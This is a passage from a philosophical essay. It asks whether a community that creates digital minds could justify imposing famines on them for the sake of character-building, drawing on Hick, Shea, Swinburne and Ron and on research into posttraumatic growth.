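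One reply Hemmingsen considers is that perhaps we should work for a just world, even though reaching it would be bad for our character, because the work itself improves us. Hemmingsen answers that nobody can act well by ignoring the expected results, and that it would be selfish to sacrifice later generations' chances of growth for our own. This seems hasty, since people who end hunger for their grandchildren are hardly sacrificing them, and few of the grandchildren would object. Another reply is that natural disasters would give people enough to struggle against even in a perfectly just society. But if so, it would be wrong to eliminate disease, and the long history of human injustice served no purpose.

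A community faces an awkward choice once its inhabitants have beaten the famine. It could bring the famine back, perhaps with a blight that kills the new grain. That would destroy the work of people who had shown just the patience and care it hoped for, and some would probably conclude that effort is useless. Or it could let the success stand. It would then be accepting that later generations can live good lives without famine, and would have to explain why the first generation could not. The likely explanation is that virtue is worth more to people who have struggled for it, as Hick believes. That might justify giving the first generation something to overcome, but not a famine that breaks 40 in every 100 people who starve in it.

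### Finishing the work after death

Because soul-making so often fails in this life, Hick appeals to life after death as well as to mystery. In a passage reprinted as *Evil and the Infinite Future Good* (1966), he says that a Christian theodicy has to take life after death seriously. If there are "finally wasted lives and finally unredeemed sufferings", then God is either less than perfectly loving or not in control of creation. A community that lets Tom die broken and provides nothing afterwards is responsible for a finally wasted life. It cannot defend this with Hick's theodicy, because Hick considered life after death an indispensable part of it.

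A community that does provide a later life is better placed, but it has to say what that life will do for Tom. Hick believes that everyone will eventually share in a good that never ends, and that an infinite good makes any finite suffering on the way to it worthwhile. He rejects what he calls the "book-keeping view", in which those who suffered most get the happiest afterlives as compensation. No community can promise an endless good, since its machines will stop some day. The most it can offer is a very long and happy life, which has a finite value that has to be weighed against the starvation.

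Even if Tom's later life were infinitely good, it would not follow that he had to starve. If he could have enjoyed the same later life without starving, the starvation contributed nothing to it. If a sufficiently good ending were enough to justify suffering, a creator could excuse any cruelty by adding one. Hick avoids this problem by treating earthly struggles as part of how people become fit for the Kingdom of God. The community would similarly have to show that being broken was part of how Tom improved, and not just something that happened to him first.

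The community might simply repair Tom. Hick considers whether God could perfect people instantly when they die, and sees two difficulties. The perfect individual might be a replacement for the flawed person who died. And if God can make people perfect in an instant, all their moral effort on earth was unnecessary. Both difficulties apply to a community that can edit minds. If it rewrites Tom overnight, the brave and caring person who wakes up may not be Tom. If he is still Tom, the community could have made him brave and caring without a famine. It also can't justify the famine by the special worth of hard-won virtue, because Tom got his virtue from an editor.

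Hick prefers a slow process after death in which people go on growing through their own free responses. He compares God to a psychotherapist who knows every heart perfectly and has unlimited time for each patient. Such a therapist could in theory fail, but Hick considers success a practical certainty. A community with a limited budget and an imperfect understanding of its inhabitants can't be that certain. It would have to say how many of the 40 it expects to restore and why it thinks so, and they remain broken until it restores them.

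Hick quotes Léon Bloy's remark that suffering passes but having suffered never does, and wonders whether even endless joy could heal the deepest scars. He suggests that forgiveness and reconciliation may transform the memories, or that the journey to heaven may be so long that people eventually forget their lives on earth. A creator might be able to delete Tom's memories of the famine directly, which could spare him a great deal of pain but wouldn't by itself restore the courage he lost. Deleting Ruth's memories would be risky if what she learned depends on remembering how she learned it.

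### How often hardship improves people

The figures for the famine world are invented, but psychologists have studied what hardship does to real people. They call improvement after a terrible event posttraumatic growth. *Does Growth Require Suffering?* (Mangelsdorf, Eid and Luhmann, 2018) distinguishes it from recovery with the example of a father who loses his only child to leukaemia and withdraws from his partner and friends. He has recovered if he slowly rebuilds those relationships until they are as good as before, and he has grown only if they become better.

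Growth seems common when researchers ask people about it. Mangelsdorf and colleagues cite a review in which 58 to 83 percent of participants reported some growth. The usual instrument is the Posttraumatic Growth Inventory, a questionnaire about how an event has changed someone's relationships, sense of new possibilities, personal strength, spirituality and appreciation of life. It is hard to answer accurately, because people have to judge how close they are to their friends now, compare that with how close they were before the event, and then decide how much of the difference the event caused. Many studies first contact people months or years after the event.

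In 2009, Patricia Frazier and colleagues checked people's reports of growth by measuring them over time and comparing the measured changes with the changes they believed had happened. Mangelsdorf and colleagues summarise the results: perceived and measured change were significantly associated only for spirituality, and people tended to overestimate their own development. Other studies they cite found that people who report more growth also tend to have more anxiety or more symptoms of posttraumatic stress, so some reports of growth may be a way of coping with damage.

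Mangelsdorf and colleagues therefore left out studies that relied on people's own impressions of how they had changed. They combined 122 longitudinal studies, which measured the same people repeatedly and covered 154 independent samples and 98,436 participants. In studies that began before the event, self-esteem, relationships and mastery (a sense of being able to manage one's life) tended to improve after both good and bad events, and they found no general evidence that bad events had the stronger effect. They found no genuine growth in meaning or spirituality. Most of the studies with control groups found no significant difference between people who had gone through the event and people who had not, so the event may not have caused the improvement. People also mature as they get older, particularly in young adulthood, which could explain some of it.

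The finding about good events is the most damaging for the community. If people gain as much from happy upheavals as from terrible ones, a creator can't assume that growth requires suffering. But hardship may still improve some people, because an average can stay flat while some grow and others break, as in the famine world. The studies also didn't quite measure the outcomes that interest Hick, since people can gain self-esteem without becoming braver or more compassionate. And although the studies didn't ask people to judge how they had changed, they still relied on self-reports at each point.

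A 2010 study by Mark Seery, Alison Holman and Roxane Cohen Silver gives more support to the community's view that hardship can improve people. They followed a national sample of Americans for several years and found that people who had lived through some adversity had better mental health and well-being than people who had lived through a great deal or none. This fits the idea that some difficulty does people good and too much harms them. But nobody assigned the adversity at random, and people who have met none may be unusual in other ways. The study also measured distress and satisfaction with life, which are not the same as good character.

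Researchers still disagree about how much growth is real. Science News' *The idea that many people grow following trauma may be a myth* reports that some speakers at a 2022 psychology conference called the findings "largely illusory", mainly because most people struggle to assess their own growth over time. ISSEP's *Do we really know if adversity makes us stronger?*, written by someone who has spent ten years on the question, describes it as unsettled and calls for more studies that also measure people before the event. The Inventory remains in use, and *Posttraumatic Growth as a Pathway to Wellness for Individuals and Organizations*, from December 2025, describes its five areas as well supported by studies in various cultures. This support is evidence that people's answers fall into a consistent pattern, which could happen even if the people had not changed.

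Believing that hardship improves you may have benefits of its own. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Seeing struggle as growth linked to higher self-esteem and life satisfaction*, reports on four daily diary studies by Gülnaz Kiper and colleagues on the belief that difficulties build character. The title links self-esteem and life satisfaction to this belief, which tells us little about whether the difficulties themselves built character.

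### Minds built differently

The more closely created minds resemble ours, the more of this evidence applies to them. If the inhabitants are accurate simulations of human brains living in something like human societies, the evidence should carry over fairly well, including the evidence that extreme adversity does harm. Even among people, responses to events vary with culture. In *What makes a thriver?*, Mangelsdorf and Eid (2015) asked 555 people in the United States and 599 in India to rank the impact of life events. The Americans saw bad events as more powerful than good ones, while the Indians saw the reverse. Mangelsdorf and Eid also propose that growth depends less on whether an event is good or bad than on how people process it, with help from supportive relationships, positive emotions and finding meaning in what happened.

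The creator of a digital mind may be able to decide how easily it despairs, how quickly it recovers and how much it learns from a mild setback. A community that built people like Tom therefore can't treat their fragility as a fact of nature, the way parents have to treat their children's. It also can't cite human resilience as evidence that its inhabitants will cope, unless it built them to be resilient in the same way. Evidence that some adversity is good for human character wouldn't show that these minds need any.

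The doubts about self-reports carry over more readily, because they apply to any mind that can misjudge its own past. If the inhabitants say that the famine made them better people, the enforcer should ask what they were like before it and how similar inhabitants developed without one. It should be even warier if the community chose the inhabitants' beliefs, because a creator could build minds that are sure every hardship has improved them, and those minds would say so even after a hardship had broken them.

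## Whether the same good could be had more gently

The community could have softened the famine world in ways other than capping the shortages, as design B does. It also chose how easily the inhabitants despair, what they remember and whether all of them can feel, and it could have chosen differently. Some of these changes would have removed part of the good the community wanted, and it may not have had the skill to make others.

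### What a creator can attain

An all-powerful being would need to allow suffering for the sake of a good only if the good were logically impossible without it. In *Philosophy of Religion*, Hick considers it a contradiction for a free person to be certain always to act rightly. Mackie had argued that if people can freely choose the good once, they could do so every time, and that a good God would have made people who did. Hick replies that if God caused people to choose well, they would resemble a patient acting out a hypnotist's suggestions, who feels free but is not free in relation to the hypnotist. If Hick is right, even an all-powerful God could not create free people without risking wrongdoing.

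A community that builds digital worlds will be limited by its skill, money and foresight long before it is limited by what is logically possible. So one creator may be unable to produce a good without suffering when another creator can, and the same creator may learn how to a decade later. If a neighbouring community builds a world like design B and publishes the code, starvation is no longer necessary for anyone who can copy it.

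In *The Problem of Evil in Virtual Worlds*, Shea (2017) grants that human creators could not predict the lives of individual inhabitants, but says they could be confident that the average inhabitant of a zombie apocalypse would be worse off than the average inhabitant of a rich world devoted to art and science. Shea holds creators responsible for a world's faults to the extent that they can make such comparisons.

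Cost is a weak excuse for choosing the harsher design. Suppose each inhabitant costs more to run under design B, so that the community can afford 1,000 minds under A but only 600 under B. It could still have avoided starving anyone by making a smaller world. Shea assumes that nobody is obliged to create new beings, even happy ones, and if that is right, not creating the other 400 wrongs nobody. The community might also argue that a slower, kinder project would have let crueller rivals get there first. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, consider this defence for an imaginary company that mistreats Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain. They point out that it tends to be self-fulfilling, since developers who all reason this way create the race they fear.

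### Shea's argument

Shea starts from Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives people whatever pleasant experiences they like and makes them forget that they ever plugged in. Most people say they would refuse. Shea thinks this is partly because nothing inside the machine is worth caring about, and suggests filling its virtual world with artificial minds that deserve moral concern. A user could then have real friends and do them real good. But the inhabitants would have to need help, and their abilities would have to be modest enough for this particular user to make a difference to them. Shea sets out the problem like this:

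1. Any virtual world worth creating, from the user's point of view, will contain significant evil, such as suffering and frustrated desires.
2. It is wrong to create a virtual world with significant evil when one has the power and knowledge to create one with less.
3. The user has the power and knowledge to create a world with less evil.
4. So it is wrong to create any virtual world that is worth creating from the user's point of view.

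Premise 2 rules out avoidable evil no matter how much good would be lost with it. A creator can always reduce the evil in a world by putting fewer people in it, and an empty world has none. Read literally, the premise would forbid almost any world that people would want to live in. Shea expects it to be disputed, and treats the traditional theodicies as objections to premises 2 and 3. A more reasonable premise would be that it is wrong to create a world with significant evil when one could create a world with less evil and as much good, or nearly as much.

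With that change, premise 3 also has to include the claim that the user could reduce the evil and keep the good. Users could certainly reduce cruelty that adds nothing to their sense of purpose. But according to premise 1, they can't have a worthwhile world without significant evil, so at some point no gentler world would satisfy them, and the conclusion no longer follows. The remaining question is whether one person's sense of purpose is worth the suffering of the people who supply it. If the suffering is severe, it is hard to see how it could be. Shea suggests that a weightier purpose, such as research that would benefit the inhabitants of other worlds, might justify more suffering.

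The community with the famines says that its inhabitants get the benefit, so it has a better answer on proportionality than Shea's user. It would probably dispute the revised premise 3 by saying that no gentler world would make people as brave.

### Free will, natural laws and compensation

Free will is a weaker excuse for human creators than for God. Many theists think God could not give people libertarian free will, the power to make choices that nothing settles in advance, without risking evil. Shea sees no way for human creators to grant or withhold this power, so he instead considers autonomy, the capacity to govern one's own actions. Autonomy does not make evil inevitable. The villains in a war game may act autonomously, but their creator could have given them a more peaceful society or made them less prone to violence.

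Ignorance excuses human creators more than it would excuse God. Critics of theism say that God could have picked a world in which everyone freely chooses well, but human creators can't foresee the choices in even one world. Shea also doubts that they could write a program to step in whenever one inhabitant was about to harm another. It would have to predict how the world's memory states would change and work out what those states meant for each mind's well-being, and if it succeeded, the user's choices would stop mattering. So nobody should expect a creator to prevent every injury. But a creator could still write a program that delivers food to anyone who has gone a week without it, since that requires no prediction.

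The need for stable natural laws provides a similar partial excuse for allowing suffering. Shea takes this defence from the philosopher Richard Swinburne, and agrees that nobody could carry out long-term projects in a world without regularities. An all-powerful creator could break the laws whenever nobody would notice, but Shea thinks human creators could not, because their program would have to judge whether scientists might find traces of the exception long afterwards. This counts against relieving famines secretly. But a creator can prevent much suffering without breaking any laws, for example by leaving out some germs and predators or limiting how fast animals reproduce.

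Shea also denies that human creators could compensate inhabitants whose lives go badly. An afterlife of endless pleasure would be another experience machine, which the inhabitants would probably dislike as much as we do. An afterlife full of people to help would need new victims, who would need an afterlife of their own, and soon there would be more worlds than anyone had the resources to run. Shea overlooks a simpler afterlife, in which Tom could move to a comfortable world with other people who had been through famines. They could make friends and look after one another, and nobody would have to suffer badly to give him a purpose.

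That still would not make it acceptable to starve him. Bradley and Saad borrow an example from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in which someone punches a colleague in the nose and defends the punch by saying he once supported her pay rise.

Shea concludes that theodicies can excuse a minimal amount of evil in a virtual world, but not the significant amount that a world modelled on ours would contain. Shea does not say exactly where "minimal" ends, and design B, which breaks five people, may already exceed that limit.

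Shea gives soul-making very little attention, saying that limited human creators clearly could not design a world with the capacity for it. That seems too quick. Parents, coaches and armies all form character, though not reliably, and people able to build a conscious mind might learn to do it too. If Shea is right, the community's defence fails even before we compare designs, because nobody could have relied on its famines to make anyone brave.

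### Milder worlds

Suppose Ruth looks after a hungry neighbour all winter. Someone who believes in soul-making can point to three goods: Ruth gains a lasting trait of being more caring, her history includes the difficult choices through which she gained it, and her neighbour gets fed. Internet Infidels' *A Response to Clement Dore's Soul-Making Theodicy* draws part of this distinction, separating the value of a disposition to act well from the value of actually responding well to suffering. Some gentler designs preserve all three goods, while others preserve only the trait.

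The simplest change would have been for the community to give its inhabitants hardier grain from the beginning. They would have lost the achievement of breeding it themselves, but they would still have had to plant it, store it and decide who got how much in a bad year. They could still have become patient and generous through their own efforts, and their generosity would still have fed people.

A cap removes the extremes of hardship and keeps the rest. It might limit intensity, so that hunger never gets past a certain point, or duration, so that no shortage lasts longer than a season. Hick's objection to a painless world, where falling children float to the ground, doesn't apply to a capped one, because a child who falls out of a tree there may still break her arm, and anyone who pushed her has still done something wrong.

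A cap on how severe hardship can get might make courage less necessary, since a woman who knows she can't starve needs less of it to give away her last meal. But she will still be hungry that night, and people don't usually think less of firefighters for wearing protective equipment. The community could also build the cap into the laws of its world, for instance with a blight that never destroys more than a third of a crop.

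### Victims who feel nothing

Some suffering in the famine world is supposed to improve people other than the sufferer, and that may not require the sufferer to feel anything. Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019), in *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks*, note that some people in a simulation might have no experiences. These people might follow simple scripts or be what philosophers call zombies, which behave exactly like conscious people.

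In the version of Tom's story where only the sight of his collapse could have moved his neighbours to organise relief, a character that feels nothing could have collapsed in his place. The neighbours could not have told the difference and would have organised the same relief, which would still have reached anyone who really was hungry. So the community cannot say that it had to ruin Tom to get his neighbours to act.

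The neighbours would become more caring through their own efforts. But someone who spent the winter nursing the character would have helped nobody and made no friend. The missing friendship matters if suffering is meant to bring people closer together, as in one theodicy described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

The creator would also have to be sure that the character felt nothing. To pass for a starving friend, the character might need much of the machinery that makes the other inhabitants conscious. Turchin and colleagues mention that consciousness may be a general side effect of computation, in which case the character might suffer too. They also consider that consciousness may take a lot of extra computing power. Characters that feel nothing would then need less computing power than real victims, so a creator could hardly claim to have too little computing power to use them.

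### Agony that nobody feels

Another way to spare real inhabitants the worst might be to switch off their experience whenever their pain rose above a certain threshold. Turchin and colleagues suggest this in reply to the argument that no benevolent intelligence would simulate a past as painful as ours. People would be zombies while their experience was off, and afterwards they would have false memories of having been in pain.

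Switching off experience during the worst weeks might suit Nora, who is improved by starvation but not by milder hunger. If remembering that she starved is enough to change her, she could have the memory without the worst of the pain. But she probably would not have earned the change, since she was not conscious during those weeks and so could not have been brave. The memory could also do harm. Hick observes that people forget physical pain quickly, while the memory and effects of mental anguish can last a lifetime. Switching off experience would therefore help someone with severe burns more than someone whose child had died. It might not help Tom at all if remembering the famine is what breaks him.

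In *Functionally Effective Conscious AI Without Suffering*, Agarwal and Edelman (2020) suspect that consciousness, and especially a sense of self, mainly helps a system learn. An artificial agent might therefore do routine work without a sense of self, which would leave it unable to suffer, and have "sentinel" programs restore that sense for hard choices and threats to its survival. This is the opposite of stopping experience in emergencies. If they are right about what consciousness is for, someone whose experience stops in an emergency loses it when she has the most to learn. The creator would have to add the lesson afterwards, along with the memory.

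### Ready-made people

A creator that can write a convincing memory of a famine may not need to simulate the famine. It could start Ruth as an adult who remembers a hard childhood and has the character that such a childhood would have formed.

Hemmingsen similarly suggests that God could have created the universe in an instant, with a just society already in place and an apparent history leading up to it. For Hick only the growth of individuals is valuable in itself, so it should not matter whether the earlier centuries really happened. This is a strong argument against starving generations so that their descendants can inherit good institutions, since the descendants could still grow through troubles of their own. The argument is weaker for Ruth's childhood. If the community invents her past, she has the trait, but she never earned it and never helped the people she remembers helping.

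Making a finished character may also involve suffering. Emma, the emulation that Bradley and Saad imagine, begins as a rough average of brain scans from thousands of volunteers. The company that makes her cannot write in the values it wants directly, so it trains her for millions of subjective years, partly by making her stressed, anxious or afraid whenever she has an unwanted thought. It destroys many versions of her along the way. A community that made Ruth like this would have replaced the suffering of the famine with suffering during her training. Once she existed, though, it might be able to copy her without repeating the process.

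Another option is to build minds that welcome whatever happens to them. Shea imagines a world of masochists who enjoy the injuries that careless users cause them, and thinks users who knew this might lose interest because they could no longer make a real difference. Bradley and Saad discuss Schwitzgebel and Garza's example of Sun Probe, a conscious scientific instrument designed to take immense pleasure in plunging into the sun. They worry that a mind made to sacrifice itself for something trivial would lack self-respect, and that such minds might never get a chance to reconsider the values they were given. This option is also a poor way to form character, because nobody needs patience to put up with something she enjoys.

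### Minds that cannot suffer

Removing a mind's capacity for pain could harm it in other ways. Bradley and Saad consider developing Emma with a disabled pain centre, and think this would probably damage her ability to function, which would be bad for her and for anyone she might have helped. They compare it with trying to stop a person from ever entering a certain psychological state while leaving the rest of their psychology alone.

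The company could instead watch for states that correspond to pain in humans and prevent them. But Emma's brain states are unlike those of any normal person for much of her training, so neuroscientists might not know which ones hurt. Bradley and Saad add that the company has an incentive to prevent the appearance of suffering, which is not the same as preventing suffering. A community trying to satisfy an enforcer would have the same incentive.

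Agarwal and Edelman also think that a mind needs some bad feelings. Following the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, they describe suffering as a bad feeling that someone experiences as their own and cannot escape. Removing either the bad feelings or the sense of self would prevent suffering, but they argue it would also stop the mind from working properly, because a mind has to care whether it reaches its goals. They cite simulations suggesting that a mix of positive and negative feelings motivates an agent better than positive feelings alone. They also consider making a system constantly aware that its experiences are only representations, but expect this to slow it down without giving it any useful information.

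One proposal is to leave the bad feelings in place and instead change what the system identifies with. Some meditators learn to identify with bare awareness rather than a particular self. A machine trained to do the same might have bad feelings without suffering from them, because it would not regard them as happening to it.

Their other proposal is based on reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward, in which one part of a system may choose actions while another evaluates the results. A system that identified only with the part that acts could not escape the bad feelings that poor evaluations cause. Identifying with both parts might make those feelings easier to bear. Agarwal and Edelman leave open whether either proposal would work without making the system less capable.

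If the meditating machines worked, they might be kind, since Agarwal and Edelman expect them to feel a deep sameness with other conscious beings. It is less clear that they could be brave, because someone who does not experience danger as a threat to herself may act well in an emergency but has less fear to overcome.

Even if every mind needs the capacity for pain, it doesn't follow that anybody has to starve. A child learns to keep away from a hot stove by touching it briefly, and holding her hand there would teach her nothing more.

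### Virtue won through struggle

Hick would object to several of these designs that virtue is worth more when people have struggled for it. Hemmingsen explains that Hick needs this claim because he concedes that God could have created people who were free and morally perfect from the start. Such people would never do wrong, even when tempted. Freedom alone therefore can't explain why God made people morally immature, so Hick holds that goodness built up through a person's own right choices is intrinsically more valuable than goodness the person was created with.

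A real history of struggle logically requires struggle. Not even an all-powerful creator can give someone that history without the struggle, although it can give them the memory of one.

Hick admits that he can't establish the claim by argument and calls it a "basic value-judgment". It has some appeal, since most people would feel differently about a friend's patience if they learned that a technician had installed it last week. But they would probably still want patient friends, and someone the friend had sat with through an illness would have little reason to care where the patience came from. So the trait keeps most of its value to other people without the history, which mainly adds to the credit the person deserves. The community has to show that this extra credit is worth the suffering of everyone who goes through the famine, including those who break and earn none.

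Hick's claim also leaves open how much struggle people need. Hemmingsen imagines a scale on which 0 is complete moral immaturity and 100 is perfection. If virtue is worth more the further someone has come, starting people higher on the scale makes their virtue less valuable. If any amount of earning is enough, a creator could start everyone at 99 and let them earn the last point, which Hemmingsen thinks would make Hick's emphasis on struggle absurd.

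It is more sensible to judge virtue by whether people have made a fair number of hard choices for themselves, wherever they began, than by how far they have come. Measuring the distance would give a creator a reason to make the inhabitants cruel and cowardly, so that they had further to go, and nobody would admire parents who raised a child on that principle. Hemmingsen argues that any dividing line between earned and unearned virtue would be arbitrary. But there might not be a line, because the value could rise quickly with the first real difficulties and then level off.

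People can struggle without suffering. Hick is talking about people who choose rightly when they could have done otherwise, and many temptations are pleasant. Someone who turns down a bribe, or admits a mistake nobody else would have noticed, has earned some of her honesty without going hungry. The 58 people who grow under design B also earn their growth, through a shortage that really happened to them. So Hick's claim is a good objection to inventing Ruth's childhood, and perhaps to switching off Nora's experience, but not to capping the famine.

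### What the inhabitants would have to believe

Characters who feel nothing and false memories usually work only if the inhabitants don't know about them. Shea understands why a user might want to hide that they created a world. The inhabitants might fear or worship the user instead of treating them as an equal, and the truth might make their science, politics and religion seem trivial. But Shea does not think this justifies deceiving them about the basic nature of their world, just as similar worries would not justify a government or church suppressing inconvenient research. In Shea's view, creators need not tell every inhabitant immediately, regardless of that inhabitant's emotional or intellectual capacities, but they must provide a way to find out.

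Bradley and Saad also treat large-scale deception as a wrong. The company often lets Emma believe that she has escaped into the real world, to see what she will do. Bradley and Saad object that this deception is so extensive and that it is not mainly for Emma's benefit. If the community surrounded Ruth with neighbours who were not conscious, it could at least say that this helped her grow and spared other people pain. But the deception would still be enormous, since she would be wrong about which of the people she loved were conscious.

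If the community had to choose between deceiving Ruth and starving Tom, deceiving Ruth would seem much less bad. But if she found out, she could lose a friend she had known for years and start to wonder whether anyone else had feelings. She might even let a real neighbour go hungry because she took him for another character who felt nothing. The community could avoid this by letting everyone know which characters feel nothing, just as medical students know when they are practising on a dummy. People would still learn something from looking after these characters, though they would probably develop less compassion.

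The harsher designs can also involve deception. If the inhabitants of design A think their famines are bad luck, they are badly mistaken about their world, and a community that owes them the truth will have to admit that it planned for them to starve. A cap built into the laws of nature doesn't need to be secret, because the inhabitants would still have to get through the winter on short rations even if they knew who put it there and why.

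## Goods that cannot exist without the suffering

A cap on the famine preserves most of what the community hoped its inhabitants would gain. To defend the uncapped famine, the community could name a good that logically requires the suffering, such as relieving misery or ending a famine. Swinburne's lecture *The Problem of Evil* appeals to goods of this kind to explain diseases and other natural evils. Swinburne argues that help matters most to people who are suffering, and that giving such help is logically impossible unless someone suffers. God could have tested our kindness just as well with people who only seemed to be in pain, but Swinburne rejects that world because it would deceive us and because we would have no real responsibility for anyone.

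A creator who appeals to such goods automatically meets the necessity condition. For example, a world with less misery has less misery to relieve, so no gentler design can supply as much of the good of relieving it. The remaining dispute is over whether the good is worth the suffering and who receives it.

### Ron's mini creators

Ron (2026) makes the most ambitious use of such a good in *A Luzzattian world-building theodicy*. Ron starts from the claim by Moshe Chaim Luzzatto, an eighteenth-century Italian rabbi and kabbalist, that God created evil so that people could remove it. Luzzatto thought that people given a perfect world would feel shame, like a beggar taking charity, but could enjoy it without shame if they perfected it themselves. Ron doesn't think this is enough to justify evil, because God could have made people who feel no shame, and because a world without evil would be worth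 a little shame.

Ron replaces that good with another, being a "mini creator". People are mini creators to the extent that their actions bring the world closer to the utopia God has planned for it. They can make the world more like that utopia or reduce the work that remains, as when someone invents a technology that people misuse at first but later use well. Preserving what others have built also counts. This good is greater when people's effects reach further and last longer, when they intend those effects, and when they act on their own initiative. Ron considers it valuable in itself, whether or not it is pleasant, because it makes people significant in the way God is and gives them a share in God's project.

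Ron's view suits the famine world better than Hick's theodicy does in one respect. If the inhabitants breed a hardier grain, their success is a problem for a creator who thinks, as Hick's does, that they need adversity. On Ron's view, the famine was there so that they could do this.

Ron considers whether God could have had people build a perfect world without anyone being a victim. They might build it from nothing. Or they might have "plot armour", like fictional characters whom the author needs alive, so that earthquakes always struck close enough to notice but too far away to hurt anyone. People who knew they were safe might stop taking the work seriously. But Ron concedes that God could hide the protection from them, and could keep them motivated with much less suffering than our world contains.

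So Ron rejects these worlds for another reason. Freedom from suffering is part of the final utopia, and people who have it from the start can't bring it about. He finds the same fault in partial protection, which removes the chance to end severe suffering, and in an "easy-bake world", where people can solve every problem without effort. By this reasoning, the cap in design B is a defect because it prevents anyone there from ever being the person who ended starvation.

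Ron calls the resulting view "yo-yo theology", because the further a yo-yo unwinds, the more impressive it is to roll it back up. On this view, every bit of suffering adds to the mini creatorship that someone will eventually enjoy, perhaps centuries after the victims have died. He applies this even to the hundreds of millions of years of animal suffering before humans existed, provided that the evils that caused it eventually disappear.

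One might then wonder why God didn't make the world worse. Ron gives two answers. Perhaps any world worse than ours would contain suffering so severe that it outweighs the world-building it makes possible. Or perhaps for every possible world there is a worse one, so God has to stop somewhere and the choice is partly arbitrary. Even then, Ron says, no suffering is gratuitous, because each bit of it allows more mini creatorship than would be possible without it.

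The second answer shows only that the suffering is necessary for the good. Rowe's definition also requires a *greater* good. More suffering may allow more of the good, but the extra good may not be worth the extra suffering.

The good of ending an evil is also easy to overcount. When the inhabitants end their famine, the main benefit is that nobody starves any more, but nobody would have starved in a world without famines either, so the only additional good is the achievement. Similarly, if a town council poisoned its own reservoir so that its engineers could have the honour of cleaning it, the council couldn't count the clean water as a benefit.

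Ron anticipates the objection that a theory compatible with any amount of suffering explains nothing, and replies that the theory is meant to show that God's existence is compatible with whatever amount there is, not to predict how much there should be. That is a fair reply for a theodicy, but a theory compatible with any amount of suffering doesn't give an enforcer a rule that creators could break.

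### Totals and additions

Suppose we could measure suffering and good in the same units, which is a large simplification. Let *s* be the suffering in a world and *g* the good that the world would lack without that suffering.

In the simplest case the good is a fixed multiple of the suffering, so *g* = *ks*. If *k* is 1.2, then 100 units of suffering produce 120 units of good. Every amount of suffering passes the test if *k* is greater than 1, and no amount passes if *k* is less than 1. When *k* is greater than 1, a creator who wants the largest surplus of good over suffering should keep adding suffering. The verdict on every world therefore depends on *k*, and nobody knows how to measure it.

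Swinburne argues, roughly, that if one person maimed in the Lisbon earthquake had a chance to show courage, and that person's relatives had a chance to help, then a thousand people maimed meant a thousand such chances. He thinks that whatever justifies the one case justifies the thousand. But he accepts a limit to what God could let any one person suffer. In a later paper, *Why a Christian God would permit so much human suffering*, Swinburne (2025) calls death God's "safety barrier", since nobody suffers on earth for more than a hundred years or so. Digital minds need not age or die, so their creator would have to build in such a limit deliberately.

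Now suppose that the good grows more slowly than the suffering, so that *g* = 10√*s*.

| Suffering | Good | Good minus suffering | Good added by one more unit of suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 16 | 2.36 |
| 25 | 50 | 25 | 0.99 |
| 64 | 80 | 16 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 121 | 110 | −11 | 0.45 |

A test that compares totals allows up to 100 units of suffering, where the suffering equals the good. A test of each added unit allows only 25, because the good rises at a rate of 5/√*s* per unit of suffering, and this rate falls to 1 when *s* is 25. Beyond that, each further unit of suffering adds less than one unit of good. A world with 64 units passes the test of totals with a surplus of 16, although its last 39 units of suffering added only 30 units of good.

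Under the test of totals, a creator can use the surplus good from worthwhile suffering to offset suffering that isn't worth it. Judging each addition of suffering separately prevents this, and amounts to Lazar's method of comparing options in pairs. This requires care when a good comes all at once. Half an operation does a patient no good, so the first cut would fail if judged alone. An enforcer should therefore compare whole designs with different amounts of suffering, not small parts of a single design.

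The same figures show what is wrong with Ron's second answer. The square root never stops rising, so even at 10,000 units of suffering, each further unit adds a little good. But the total good at that point is only 1,000 units, so the world is 9,000 units worse than one with neither the suffering nor the good. It would be very strange to say that none of the suffering in that world was gratuitous.

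The good of ending an evil probably does level off in roughly this way. The woman who finally builds the reservoir has done more if the famines she prevents would have been severe than if they would have been mild. But if the famines before her birth had killed twice as many people, her reservoir would be the same and would save the same number of people, so it's hard to see why the extra deaths would make her more of a creator. Ron might say that the earlier deaths made the world less utopian and so gave her more to overcome. She didn't overcome those deaths, though, because the people are still dead.

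A creator can still pass the test of additions at any level of suffering by insisting that the good increases just as much. To prevent this, the enforcer has to restrict which goods count, and goods that go to someone other than the victim need the most restriction.

### Being of use

The woman who builds the reservoir may live centuries after the people who starved. In the lecture, Swinburne argues that those who starved gained something too, because being of use to others is an enormous good for anyone, even someone who never chose it and never finds out. One of his examples is a passenger who dies in a rail crash that leads to better signalling. The victim's relatives often take comfort in thinking that the death was not in vain. Swinburne argues that they are glad of the effect itself, not merely of knowing about it, so the effect must have been good for the victim whether or not anyone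 knew.

Swinburne also asks us to imagine choosing, before birth, between two very short lives. One is a few minutes of intense, drug-like pleasure that has no effect on anyone. The other is a few minutes of pain, like that of childbirth, which will do people not yet born a lot of good over several years, though we won't know this while it hurts. These people won't exist if we choose the pleasure, so we owe them nothing. He thinks the painful life is obviously the better one to have led.

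If he is right, suffering that benefits anyone else also benefits the sufferer, so a rule that sufferers must gain from their suffering would prohibit very little. The intelligence agency in Chalmers's example, which tortures simulated people to learn how humans react, could say that its victims gain the great good of being useful.

Simpson (2008), in *Avoiding the Afterlife*, objects that Swinburne fails to distinguish between very different ways of being useful. In one example, criminals have planted a bomb beside Van Gogh's *Starry Night*, and Bob saves the painting by throwing himself on the bomb. In a second version, Lee, the only expert who can disarm the bomb, does so knowing that it will kill her. In a third, some art lovers drug a bystander called Sam and use his unconscious body as a shield. All three are useful, but Simpson thinks being useful is hardly good for Sam, who didn't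 choose his role and could have been replaced by anyone else or by sandbags.

Tom is in Sam's position. He never volunteered, and if his collapse moved the neighbours to organise relief, another starving man's collapse would have moved them too. Simpson grants that it may be slightly better for a victim if some good comes of the harm. But Swinburne needs this benefit to the victim to be large enough to make a ruined life worth living, and his examples don't show that it is. In the choice before birth, someone might pick the painful life out of generosity, knowing it would be worse for them.

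Besides appealing to usefulness, Swinburne argues in the 2025 paper that benefactors have a limited right to impose suffering on the people they have benefited. On his view, parents may send a child to a school she won't enjoy, for the sake of good relations in the neighbourhood. They may allow a painful transplant of bone marrow from one of their twin babies to the other, who would die without it. A state may conscript young adults to resist a cruel invader. Even God may impose suffering only if it does not outweigh the benefits that the sufferer has received and can reasonably expect, and if it is the only way to make some comparable good possible.

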